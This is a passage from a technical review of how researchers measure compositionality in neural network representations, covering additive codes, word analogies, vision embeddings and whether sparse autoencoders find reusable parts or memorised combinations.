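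The match was poor in Andreas's experiment too, and it is not surprising that the results here are weaker. His phrases got their vectors from the contexts in which people use them, so "nest egg" could end up near words about savings. A language model that reads "nest egg" on its own has to produce a vector from the two words and whatever it learned about them. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they concern meanings, while the error is computed from vectors at one layer. A model could build an idiom's vector by a simple rule at that layer and supply the special meaning at another.

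### More complex rules than intersection

Much of the early work on networks that invent languages used coloured shapes, where the meaning of "blue circle" is the overlap between blue things and circles. "Good cook" doesn't work like this, since a good cook need not be good at anything else. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, call the simple case trivial compositionality and ask which measures can detect more complex kinds.

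They invented nine languages for describing 25 colours and 25 shapes, so they knew in advance which languages were compositional. One is trivially compositional, with a fixed letter for each colour and each shape. Six are compositional in more complex ways. For example, one has a word for "box" and calls a circle "not box", and in another a letter means a colour in first place and a shape in second. The last two are not compositional. One of these, the holistic language, assigns a different random pair of letters to every combination of colour and shape.

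Of the seven measures that Korbak and colleagues compared, only TRE gave high scores to all six of the complex languages. One of the others was topographic similarity, which asks whether inputs with similar trees have similar representations. Andreas had already proved that the two measures differ. If every input has an error of at most ε, and the distances meet some conditions on scale, then

δ(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ(d, d′) + 2ε,

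where Δ counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Similar trees must therefore have similar representations, but different trees can have similar representations as well, for example when a network represents each sum by its result.

TRE's success owes something to how the researchers set it up. Their rule was Aθ + Bθ′ again. For one colour and one shape this is no more flexible than addition, because A times the vector for "red" is just another vector for "red". But the result of the rule is a score for every letter at each place in the message, and the error is small if the correct letter gets the highest score. This makes addition surprisingly powerful. In one of the languages, shape m with colour n has letter number m − n + 10 in first place, so that letter identifies neither the shape nor the colour. Give letter number s a score of 2sm from the shape and 20s − 2sn − s²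 from the colour. The total,

2s(m − n + 10) − s²,

is highest exactly when s = m − n + 10. A simple rule fits because it adds scores and not the letters themselves.

Korbak and colleagues also tried a small neural network with 50 hidden units as the composition rule. Its error was low even on the random and holistic languages, much as a lookup table's would be, but it fit one of the compositional languages poorly. Making the rule more flexible therefore made some non-compositional languages look compositional and a compositional one look non-compositional.

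### Networks with bottlenecks

A rule applied from the bottom of a tree upward can still avoid composing meanings at each step by passing the words along and combining them only at the top. Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, showed that networks do this. They trained Tree-LSTMs, recurrent networks that compute a vector at each branching from the vectors below it, on sums and differences such as (3 + 1) − (0 + 5).

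They changed what 0 means in 12 percent of the training examples. If it occurs in the right half of an expression, it takes the value of the leftmost number, so the 0 in this example counts as 3 and the answer is −4 instead of −1. A network can no longer compute 0 + 5 from its parts. It has to keep the information that there was a zero until it combines the two halves. Ordinary Tree-LSTMs learned to do this fairly accurately, although their structure follows the tree exactly.

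Dankers and Titov then restricted how much information could pass up the tree by penalising it directly, randomly switching off units, or reducing the number of hidden units. All three hurt the exceptions much more than the regular expressions, which only require passing up a single number. The distance between a network's vectors with and without this bottleneck therefore gives a score for each input, and ranking by this score tended to place the exceptions last.

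They applied the same method to classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative. Sentences in which every part is positive had similar vectors in both networks, while the vectors of sarcastic sentences and those that reverse the sentiment of their parts differed more. A standard recurrent network classified 39 percent of sentences correctly when the test set held the least compositional ones and 51 percent when it held the most compositional. RoBERTa classified 52 and 55 percent correctly. The arithmetic results are better evidence that the method works, because no independent labels exist to show which reviews are compositional.

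### Sentence embeddings

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) goes back to plain addition. It uses 2,458 sentences from dialogues with digital assistants, such as a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema. Annotators had marked each sentence with three or four of 47 concepts, such as genre or location. The researchers averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gave 90 averages, and fitted one vector per concept so that the sum of each combination's concept vectors matched its average. They scored each combination using concept vectors fitted without it, and repeated everything with shuffled labels as a baseline.

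For SBERT, a small model designed for comparing sentences, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.78, against 0.49 with shuffled labels. The results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small were almost the same. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the similarities were 0.94 and 0.82. Guo and colleagues regard Llama's improvement over the baseline as less substantial. Measured as distance, though, the sums reduce the error to 44 percent of the baseline for the first two models and 35 percent for Llama. The correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 52 percent of the time for Llama and 59 percent for SBERT, so the ranking of the models depends on which score is used.

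Their claim that compositionality increases steadily as BERT trains raises a similar question. Before training, the similarity was 0.988 with both real and shuffled labels, because an untrained network's vectors are all nearly alike. With real labels, it rose from 0.88 after 20,000 steps to 0.95 after two million, but the shuffled baseline also rose, from 0.77 to 0.91. The ratio of the distances went from 0.53 to 0.51. On these figures, most of the additive structure had appeared by 20,000 steps and changed little afterwards.

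The parts in this experiment are topics, and averaging over sentences removes most of the differences between sentences with the same topics. The result is therefore about whether topics add up, and has little to do with grammar. When Guo and colleagues split 278 words into roots and suffixes (such as "weight", "y" and "ly" for "weightily") and fitted older word vectors in the same way, the similarity was only 0.44, though still higher than in every shuffled version.

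### A wrong rule or a wrong tree

Like a poor fit with tensor products, a high error counts only against the rule that the researcher chose. Suppose that the nine coloured shapes have these numbers:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Green | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Blue | 3 | 6 | 9 |

No sums fit all nine exactly, and the best ones miss four by 1. Multiplication fits all nine with zero error, using 1, 2 and 3 for both the colours and the shapes. It has no more freedom than addition, since doubling the colour values and halving the shape values leaves every product unchanged.

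The tree can be wrong as well. If a network represents "10 − 5 + 3" by the number 8, a researcher who groups it as 10 − (5 + 3) and applies ordinary arithmetic will expect 2 and find an error of 6. Dankers and Titov acknowledge that their rankings depend on the trees. Guo and colleagues add that the researcher's list of parts may be incomplete. If a network also represents the size of each shape, a rule with vectors only for colour and shape leaves some error no matter how regular the network is.

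One response is to try other rules and trees, but each attempt adds another chance of a good fit by accident. The alternatives should therefore be few and simple, and a researcher should test the best one on new data. Within those limits, the comparison can be informative. In the study of phrases, the small neural network could combine the two parts in more complicated ways than the weighted sum with a constant, but for the averaged representations it did no better, or only slightly better. Some of the remaining error is therefore probably not caused by the rule being slightly too simple, although Liu and Neubig didn't claim that their network was the best possible one.

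Comparing trees requires a composition rule that is sensitive to grouping. Addition isn't, because (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). An additive rule therefore cannot show that a network groups the words of "large horse painting" one way rather than the other, no matter how low its error is.

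## Additive structure and the prediction of unseen combinations

Fitting a rule adjusts it to the combinations used in the fit, so a low error on those combinations is weak evidence. A harder test is to leave some combinations out and predict their vectors from the others. This is particularly simple for an additive code, in which the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector for each part. In such a code,

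v(red, square) = v(red, circle) + v(blue, square) − v(blue, circle).

"Blue" and "circle" are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave "red" and "square". This works without estimating the vectors for the separate parts.

A lookup table would fail this test because it has no entry for the red square. The prediction may use only the three vectors on the right, so rerunning the network is not allowed either. The test is therefore a practical stand-in for the computability reading, since it requires an explicit procedure that gives the right vector for a combination that was not supplied. It is also stricter than that reading, because vectors that combine by multiplication would fail it.

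Addition fails in the earlier table where the blue triangle was 18 instead of the predicted 9. The irregular number also causes errors in predictions that use it. Predicting the blue circle from the blue triangle, the red circle (1) and the red triangle (4) gives 18 + 1 − 4 = 15 instead of 6. One failed equation shows only that the four vectors don't fit an additive pattern, and it takes several equations to find which one is irregular.

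For three colours and three shapes, five combinations are enough to predict the other four if they form a chain, such as red circle, red square, blue square, blue triangle and green triangle. Without such links, having more combinations doesn't help. If we add yellow and stars, but red and blue occur only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, then each colour and shape occurs in two combinations. But we could add any vector to the vectors for red and blue, and subtract it from those for circle and square, without changing any of the eight sums. The data therefore do not determine the vector for a red triangle.

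### Word analogies

The best-known use of this equation is on single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues learned word vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and reported that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Treating "royal" and "male" as parts of "king" is an assumption, since nothing in the word's spelling marks them. In 2017 Kenneth Church argued that such examples were often cherry-picked and did not generalise.

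Mikolov's evaluation also excluded the three input words from the possible answers, which makes the test easier than it looks. If "man" and "woman" have similar vectors, subtracting one and adding the other barely changes the vector for "king", and the word nearest to the result may be "king" itself. The evaluation could then select "queen" simply because "king" was excluded.

Zhang and McCoy kept the inputs in the list. They tested recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, with equations such as this one (shortened to three numbers):

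⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩.

Zhang and McCoy ranked all the sequences in the evaluation by their similarity to the left-hand side, and the correct one came first 99.2 percent of the time. Tensor products predict this result, because the difference between the second and third vectors depends only on which number changed and where. When they computed that difference from fitted tensor products, without running the network on those two sequences, the accuracy was at least as high. They also found that in ModernBERT, a model that produces vectors for sentences, replacing one subject with another in sentences like "the actor will see the chef" shifted the vector in much the same direction whatever the rest of the sentence was (cosine similarity 0.89).

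### Two objects in one picture

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested a simpler equation on images, in which the vector for two objects together is the sum of the vectors for each alone. They generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and an elephant with a pink ball, and ran them through a vision transformer. The sum of the first two vectors was similar to the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and both together gave a similar result. Over ten examples, the sum was more similar to the vector for the joint picture than the vectors for the two single pictures were to each other (p < 0.00001). Raw pixels showed no such advantage (p ≈ 0.88), so the additive structure was not already present in the images.

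But the baseline is easy to beat. Suppose that any two of the three pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so that the joint picture has no special relation to the other two. The sum of any two vectors still has a similarity of 0.58 with the third, because adding vectors averages out some of what is peculiar to each. Checking whether the sum is closer to an elephant with a pink ball than to an elephant with a green ball would be more informative.

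Klindt and colleagues also give an example that uses subtraction to remove whatever the pictures have in common. The vector for an elephant, plus the vector for a pink ball, minus the vector for a plain ball, is close to the vector for a pink elephant. They present this as a single local example.

### Linear and orthogonal structure in vision models

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used a larger design. They trained networks to name two properties, such as colour and digit, with n values each. Each value appeared in k of its n possible combinations during training, and they tested the networks on the remaining combinations.

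With three values and two combinations for each, the networks identified the properties in the training combinations almost perfectly. On the three new combinations, accuracy for the digit fell by around 78 percent, though in every dataset accuracy for at least one property fell by only 3 to 17 percent. Using four times as many images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem. Uselis and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity, but the networks were bound to do badly in this experiment because each value appeared in only one combination. If every 3 is red and nothing else is, a network can identify the digit from the colour, however many red 3s it is trained on.

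Their better evidence comes from increasing the number of combinations:

- With less than 10 percent of the combinations in training, the networks did no better than chance on new ones.
- Between 25 and 75 percent, a linear classifier could read both properties from the vectors almost perfectly, but the networks' own accuracy on new combinations was only 60 to 80 percent.
- Above 75 percent, sums of part vectors accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in the vectors, and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90 percent on most datasets.

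These accuracies are biased upward because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network. The middle range still shows that a classifier can extract the parts from vectors that are not yet additive.

They also prove that if the vectors are exactly additive and the part vectors are as independent as possible, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that gets all the others right. They tested this on large pretrained models by estimating part vectors from two combinations per value and using them to classify the rest. In each dataset, the best model exceeded 90 percent accuracy on at least one property, though no model was perfect. CLIP, trained on captioned images, did best on colour, and DINOv2, trained on images alone, did best on properties such as shape and orientation.

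In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in the other direction, from successful generalisation to additive vectors. They consider properties with two values each and linear classifiers trained by the usual method. If training on any permitted subset of the combinations produces a classifier that classifies them all correctly, and these classifiers also agree on the probability of each answer, then the vectors must be sums of part vectors. The shift from red to blue must also be at right angles to the shift from circle to square, so that changing the shape does not affect the evidence about colour.

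The conclusion depends on requiring equal probabilities, which no real set of classifiers will meet exactly. Uselis and colleagues point out that without such conditions, a linear classifier can classify every combination correctly even if the vectors are not sums.

In pretrained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, part vectors explained 40 to 60 percent of the variation, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. This measures fit rather than prediction, because each part vector is an average over all the combinations containing that part. To measure generalisation, Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10 percent of the combinations and tested them on another 10 percent. Models whose vectors were closer to sums of part vectors did better on the new combinations.

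### What an untrained network can do

Some of this structure may already be present in the inputs. Suppose a network receives six numbers, one for each of three colours and three shapes, with a 1 for each part present and a 0 otherwise. A red circle is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and a red square is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Each input is already the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and any linear layer preserves this additive structure, whatever its weights.

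Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analyse nonlinear networks. They call a representation compositionally structured if the dot product of two vectors depends only on how many parts the two inputs share. For the six-number inputs, the dot product is 2 for identical inputs, 1 for inputs that share one part and 0 for inputs that share none. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that infinitely wide networks with random weights preserve this property, because the dot product of two outputs depends only on the dot product of the corresponding inputs. Equally similar pairs of inputs therefore produce equally similar pairs of outputs.

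This definition does not require an additive code. If each of the nine coloured shapes had a coordinate of its own, the dot product would be 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others, which satisfies the definition although the code is a lookup table. Write K₂, K₁ and K₀ for the dot products of inputs that share two parts, one part and none. The squared distance between the vector for the red square and its prediction from the other three is then

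4(K₂ − 2K₁ + K₀).

This is 4(2 − 2 + 0) = 0 for the six-number inputs, where the prediction is exact, and 4 for the nine separate coordinates.

A single very wide layer of random ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, lies in between. After rescaling, its dot products are 1, 0.61 and 0.32. The predicted vector has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the red square and at most 0.65 with any of the other eight shapes. An untrained network would therefore get every analogy of this kind right, even if the vectors used to make the prediction were allowed as answers.

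Depth has the opposite effect. As a random ReLU network gets deeper, its vectors increasingly reflect whole combinations, and in the limit it works like a lookup table. Any claim that training produced additive structure must therefore be checked against an untrained baseline with the same architecture and inputs.

Guo and colleagues' held-out predictions for sentences show how much difference this can make. In BERT before training, the correct combination of topics was among the five nearest to the prediction 44 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing among 90 combinations. The score rose to 55 percent after 20,000 training steps, but fell back to 44 percent after a million and was 48 percent after two million. Sentences on the same topics tend to share words, and an untrained network probably preserves some of this overlap. The study's main baseline, shuffling the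 labels, cannot reveal this effect because it breaks the connection between topics and words.

In the 2026 study of vision models, an untrained CLIP model also showed some of the geometry. Shifts within one property were more alike than shifts in different properties, as in the trained models. But the average similarity between shifts in different properties was 0.32, compared with about 0.1 after training. The untrained model also had the lowest scores for additive structure and accuracy on new combinations. This is good evidence that training contributed a large part of the structure.

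### Limits on a linear readout

Even with suitable vectors, a system may give the wrong answers. Lippl and Stachenfeld consider a linear readout trained on fixed, compositionally structured vectors. For an input with two parts, its output on a training combination has the form

f₁(first part) + f₂(second part) + f₁₂(both parts together).

The last term can store a separate correction for each combination, so if the vectors encode combinations as well as parts, the readout can learn any training set. For a new combination, the last term is missing and the output is a sum of two contributions. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, explain this with a representation that has one coordinate for each part and one for each combination. The readout's weights start at zero, and training never changes the weight for a combination that does not occur in the training set.

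This excludes some simple tasks. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and that the readout has to give a high score to pairs from the same group and a low score to the rest. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, their scores are sums, and so

score(A, C) + score(D, F) = score(A, F) + score(D, C).

Both scores on the left should be high and both on the right low, which is impossible. The readout therefore cannot learn to infer that A goes with C from the fact that A goes with B and B with C. But it can learn an ordering, because each item can contribute a number based on its rank. With three or more parts, it can learn more because it can also use any pair of parts that occurred together in training.

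When addition is the right rule, the readout can still get the size of the answer wrong. In one example, the parts stand for numbers from −4 to 4 that the readout has to add, and every training pair includes a 0. If the representation partly encodes whole combinations, the readout stores some of each training answer in the correction term, which does not help with new pairs. Its answers to new pairs were therefore only two-thirds of the correct size, so 3 + 3 came out as 4. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. They found the same shrinkage in convolutional networks that added pairs of handwritten digits, and it was stronger when the digits were closer together. Their theory does not strictly apply to such networks, because training changes the internal vectors as well as the readout.

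### Comparing vectors with behaviour

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about John and Mary concerned representations, while most tests of systematicity measure only a model's behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, warn against inferring one from the other. A model may pass because the test has an easier solution than the intended one. It may also fail even though its representations are systematic, for instance if a later component doesn't use them properly.

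They recommend checking how new the test items are, using a classification that Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity is success with familiar words in new combinations, where each word stays in positions it has already occupied. Strong systematicity also covers words in new positions. By this standard, the coloured shapes test only the weak kind, because red is always a colour and never takes the place of a shape. The random split of SCAN, a well-known set of artificial commands, may be just as undemanding. Even with 98 percent of the commands held out, each test command without a conjunction appeared in the training data an average of eight times.

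Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, measured both behaviour and vectors in ordinary feedforward networks. Each task was to imitate a small network built by adding together at most three of 16 weight matrices. Larger networks trained on more tasks did better on new combinations of matrices. This is consistent with the finding that more images didn't help, because Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different combinations, which is what Uselis and colleagues mean by diversity. They also found that good results depend on which combinations are in the training data. One condition is that every group of matrices is sometimes combined with matrices outside it, unlike the colours and shapes in the example with yellow and stars.

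The tasks were described to the networks in several ways, and linear decoders were trained to recover the parts of each task, both from the description and from a hidden layer. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average.

| Description of the task | Parts decoded from the description | Parts decoded from the hidden layer | Performance on new tasks |
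|---|---|---|---|
| List of the parts | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instructions in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by a fixed network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of the task | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the first two rows, the parts were just as easy to decode before the network processed the input, so we can learn little about training from the hidden-layer scores. The last two rows are more informative because the parts became much easier to decode inside the network. But decoding is a weaker test than predicting the vectors. A network could store the colour in one coordinate, the shape in another and an arbitrary number for each combination in a third. A decoder could then read off both parts perfectly, even though the third coordinate would be unpredictable for new combinations.

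The same caution applies to the adjective study by Dhar and colleagues, in which classifiers did well on the models' vectors while the models' own answers were erratic. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on judging whether an adjective preserves an entailment, and five of the twelve scored exactly 33.33 on a second task, with inferences such as from "red car" to "red vehicle". A model that always gave the same answer would score 33.33 if the two answers were equally common, and 78.49 if its answer were right about 85 percent of the time. Some of the models may therefore have been repeating one answer, and if so, their scores would be weak evidence of how they combine adjectives and nouns.

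Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers do not show whether the models use the information in the vectors. A test for an additive code would check, for example, whether the vectors for "alleged painter", "famous thief" and "famous painter" predict the vector for "alleged thief".

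## Sparse autoencoder features as parts or as memorised combinations

In the tests so far, researchers chose the parts in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to find them. It receives a network's activation vectors without labels and learns to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs whose sums include a given direction and try to name what they have in common, such as being red. "Feature" can refer to either the property or the direction.

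Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the standard equations. For an activation vector a, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b.

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the vector by a matrix E, adds some constants and replaces negative results with zero, which gives one coefficient for each of the m directions. The second line multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds them up to get the reconstruction â. Training adjusts the matrix, the constants and the directions to make

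|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

as small as possible on average. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, with strength λ, which pushes most coefficients to zero. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using long directions with tiny coefficients.

In this setting, a network's features are compositional if its activations are sums of reusable parts. The direction for "red" should help reconstruct red circles, red squares and other red things. This is again an additive code, except that the parts are not specified in advance. But an SAE can reconstruct its data perfectly, with very few active features, without learning any reusable parts.

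### Six directions or nine

Suppose the nine coloured shapes have an exactly additive code, so the vector for a red circle is p(red) + q(circle). For simplicity, let the six part vectors have length 1 and be at right angles, and set b to zero. A dictionary with these six directions reconstructs every input exactly, using two coefficients of 1. A dictionary with nine directions, one for each combination, also reconstructs every input exactly, using a single coefficient of √2, because each input vector has length √2.

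| | Six directions | Nine directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features per input | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of coefficients | 2 | 1.41 |

The SAE's simple encoder can handle both dictionaries. To detect red, it takes the dot product of the input with the direction for red. To detect a red circle, it adds the dot products for red and for circle, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. The result is 1 for the red circle and 0 for the other eight inputs, and the encoder then multiplies it by √2.

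The penalty is therefore lower for the nine combinations. In practice, training an SAE shrinks the coefficients to reduce the penalty, which leaves a small reconstruction error, but the nine combinations still have the lower loss. With λ = 0.2, the lowest possible loss is 0.38 for the six directions and 0.27 for the nine combinations.

This holds in general because the length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths. The coefficients of an exact reconstruction must therefore add up to at least the length of the original vector, and a single direction that points the same way as the vector achieves this minimum. SAE researchers have made this point before using coloured shapes, and have extended it to the extreme case of a dictionary with a separate direction for every data point. Such a dictionary is a lookup table, and it would work just as well on random vectors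 of equal length, which have no parts to find.

A popular variant, the Top-K SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. If k is 1, only the nine directions reconstruct the shapes. If k is 2, both dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly, so the training loss doesn't favour either.

A limited dictionary size and inputs that contain a single part both make an SAE less likely to memorise combinations. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the parts need 200 directions and the combinations need 10,000, so an SAE with 2,000 directions would have to use some of them for more than one combination. (Counting the bits that this sharing saves is a separate test.) If the network sometimes represents red without any shape, the nine combination directions cannot reconstruct that vector, because each of them also adds a shape.

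The dictionaries also differ when we leave the red square out of training. The six directions still reconstruct it exactly. In an SAE whose directions are the other eight combinations, the encoder described above gives zero for all eight, because each shares at most one part with the red square, so the reconstruction is zero. Choosing the coefficients for this input individually would do better, but even the best choice, 0.47 for each of the four combinations that share the colour or the shape, leaves a third of the vector's squared length unexplained. Subtracting the blue circle from the sum of the red circle and the blue square would reconstruct the red square exactly, but an SAE's coefficients cannot be negative.

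### Local and compositional codes

In this example, the network had an additive code and the SAE memorised its combinations. A network could also itself have a separate direction for each combination. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several ways neurons could represent coloured shapes, using examples Simon Thorpe published in 1989.

A local code has a neuron for each combination, whereas a compositional code has one for each colour and each shape, so a red circle activates two neurons. The compositional code needs fewer neurons, but the local code lets neurons in the next layer respond to more sets of combinations. For example, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles, by giving positive weight only to the neurons for the first two combinations. No weighted sum can do this with a compositional code, because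 the scores for black circles and white triangles would add up to the same total as the scores for black triangles and white circles, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's task with two groups.

The local code can also represent several objects at once. The compositional code, like simple addition in Andreas's communication game, cannot distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a red square and a blue circle. Features that represent combinations are therefore useful to a network that must distinguish such cases or learn exceptions.

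Olah warns that a linear probe, which classifies using a weighted sum of activations, can detect red in the local code by adding up the neurons for all the red shapes. Olah doesn't think the code should count as having a feature for red, though.

A third way to represent the nine shapes is to give each one a different pattern across four on-off neurons, which have sixteen possible patterns. Olah calls this maximal superposition. It uses fewer neurons, but a later neuron can no longer select most colours or shapes with a weighted sum. Capacity is limited, so using more of it for superposition leaves less for composition. With m on-off neurons, a network can store only m features if any set of them may occur together, but the number can grow exponentially with m if no two ever do. Networks can mix the two strategies when only a few features are active at a time. SAEs are designed for this case,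 which is why their dictionaries usually have more directions than the activation vectors have dimensions.

### Composed features in a toy network

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether the penalty favours combinations. Their data had four features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Each input contained one colour and one shape, and the four combinations were equally common. A small network had to compress the four input numbers into two and then recover them. It placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis.

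They then trained SAEs on the two-number vectors. In one version of the data, each input's colour and shape always had the same strength. Of the five SAEs trained with the illustrated settings, only one learned a feature for even a single colour or shape. The SAEs tended to learn directions between the axes, which stand for combinations of a colour and a shape. In another version, the strengths varied independently, and to the researchers' surprise the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly.

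Readers of the post objected that in the first version the combinations were the natural features. If colour and shape always have the same strength, every data point lies on one of the two diagonals, and nothing in the data marks the original axes as special. Evan Anders agreed. For the second version, one reader argued that the data vary most along the diagonals, but an evenly filled square varies equally in every direction. The penalty can explain the result, because it is lower on average for diagonal features. If the strengths a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coefficients of separate colour and shape features add up to a + b, which averages 1, while those of diagonal features add up to √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94.

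In a further experiment, 75 percent of the inputs contained only one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but no choice of penalty or learning rate produced them reliably. The penalty alone cannot explain why some SAEs still found combinations. On the same assumptions, the coefficients add up to 0.63 on average for the separate features and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the combinations were a worse solution. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, suspected that SAEs this small get stuck during training.

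Two sets of two features are also an unusual case, because there are four features and four combinations, so an SAE can memorise the combinations without using extra directions. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to find the true features when each set is large and each combination is therefore rare. They are less sure what would happen if two particular features nearly always occurred together.

### Features that split

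In language models nobody knows the true features, but some of the features that SAEs find look like combinations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) takes an example from a 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. The SAE in that study had one feature for prepositions in scientific and statistical texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. This resembles a dictionary that has "red circle" and "red square" but not "red".

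Makelov and colleagues noticed the same tendency to split one concept into many features. They studied GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by the name that should come next, the repeated name and the order in which the two names first appear. They approximated the activations as an overall average plus one vector for each of these three attributes. To find the vector for "the next name is Mary", they averaged the activations for all sentences with that answer and subtracted the overall average. They used this dictionary of known parts as a standard for judging SAEs. Some recent kinds of SAE came close to that standard, but the choice of attributes mattered a great deal, and other tasks would require a new analysis.

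They also scored how well a single feature matches an attribute by combining precision (the share of the feature's uses that have the attribute) with recall (the share of cases of the attribute that the feature covers). In the shapes example, a feature that responds only to red circles has a precision of 1 for red but a recall of one-third, so its combined score is 0.5. A feature for red itself scores 1. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly could easily miss the difference, since those inputs would all be red in both cases.

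SAE features can also be something other than reusable parts or memorised combinations. The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on artificial data with curved structures such as spheres and rings. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three outcomes. An SAE can give every point on the curve its own feature, reconstruct all the points from a small shared set of features, or use features that each cover a region. It reports the last of these, an intermediate outcome, in real networks. For example, one feature responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, each covering part of a curve that represents temperature. These features are not memorised data points, but they are also not reusable parts in the way that "red" is.

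### New combinations and the fixed encoder

The eight-direction dictionary failed on the red square partly because it lacked the right directions and partly because its encoder didn't use the directions it had as well as it could. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two problems in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They generated artificial vectors as sums of known directions, so the code was additive by construction. They then tested whether various methods could recover familiar parts from new combinations.

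Their vectors had more parts than dimensions, so the directions could not all be at right angles. A small example shows why this causes trouble for linear probes. Suppose that three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which are not scaled to length 1. The pairs then have these vectors:

concepts 1 and 2: (1, 1)

concepts 2 and 3: (−1, 0)

concepts 1 and 3: (0, −1)

A simple linear probe trained to detect concept 1 from the first two pairs, with the third left out, assigns each new vector to the closer of the two training examples. The third pair's vector, (0, −1), is 2.24 from the example that contains concept 1 and 1.41 from the one that doesn't, so the probe wrongly classifies concept 1 as absent. Checking whether the first coordinate is above −0.5 would give the right answer for all three pairs, but nothing in the training data favours that rule.

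Sparse coding is an older method that solves a separate problem for each input. Given the three directions, it finds the coefficients that reconstruct (0, −1) with the smallest total. These are 1 for concepts 1 and 3 and 0 for concept 2, although concepts 1 and 3 did not occur together in training. An SAE avoids solving a new problem each time by applying one fixed encoder to every input. The encoder may be accurate for the combinations it was trained on and much less accurate for others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

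Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, for a million concepts of which 100 are active at once, nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions, while linear methods need about 20,000. The formulas behind these figures leave out constant factors, but in their experiments the factor for sparse coding was only about two. Many language models have activation vectors with around 4,000 dimensions.

The main experiments tested whether each method could detect when the strength of part 1 was above 0.5. Part 1 occurred only with parts from one half of the list during training, and only with parts from the other half during the test. Sparse coding with the true directions was right about 97 percent of the time on the new combinations, even with 10,000 parts, so the vectors did contain the information needed for the task.

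Sparse coding is harder when the directions are unknown. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a classical method that alternates between finding the coefficients for each input and improving the directions. With up to 500 parts, it was right about 92 percent of the time on new combinations, compared with 83 percent for the linear probe. With 10,000 parts, it no longer found the right directions, and the correlation between its coefficients and the true strengths fell to about 0.3. It did nearly as badly on familiar combinations as on new ones.

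SAEs gave no consistent advantage over probing the original vectors, and more data did not help them. In a test with 100 parts, 1,000 training examples were enough to raise the classical method's correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98, while the SAEs did much worse however many examples they were trained on. With 5,000 parts, of which ten were active, a standard SAE activated about 120 features for each input, and only about 1 percent of them were correct.

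Barin-Pacela and colleagues changed their explanation for the SAEs' failure between versions of the paper. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they attribute it to the fixed encoder and say that sparse coding at test time helps substantially, even with an SAE's own dictionary. In an updated version, they conclude that the dictionary is the main problem. When they kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding, the correlation usually stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whereas the classical method, using its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95.

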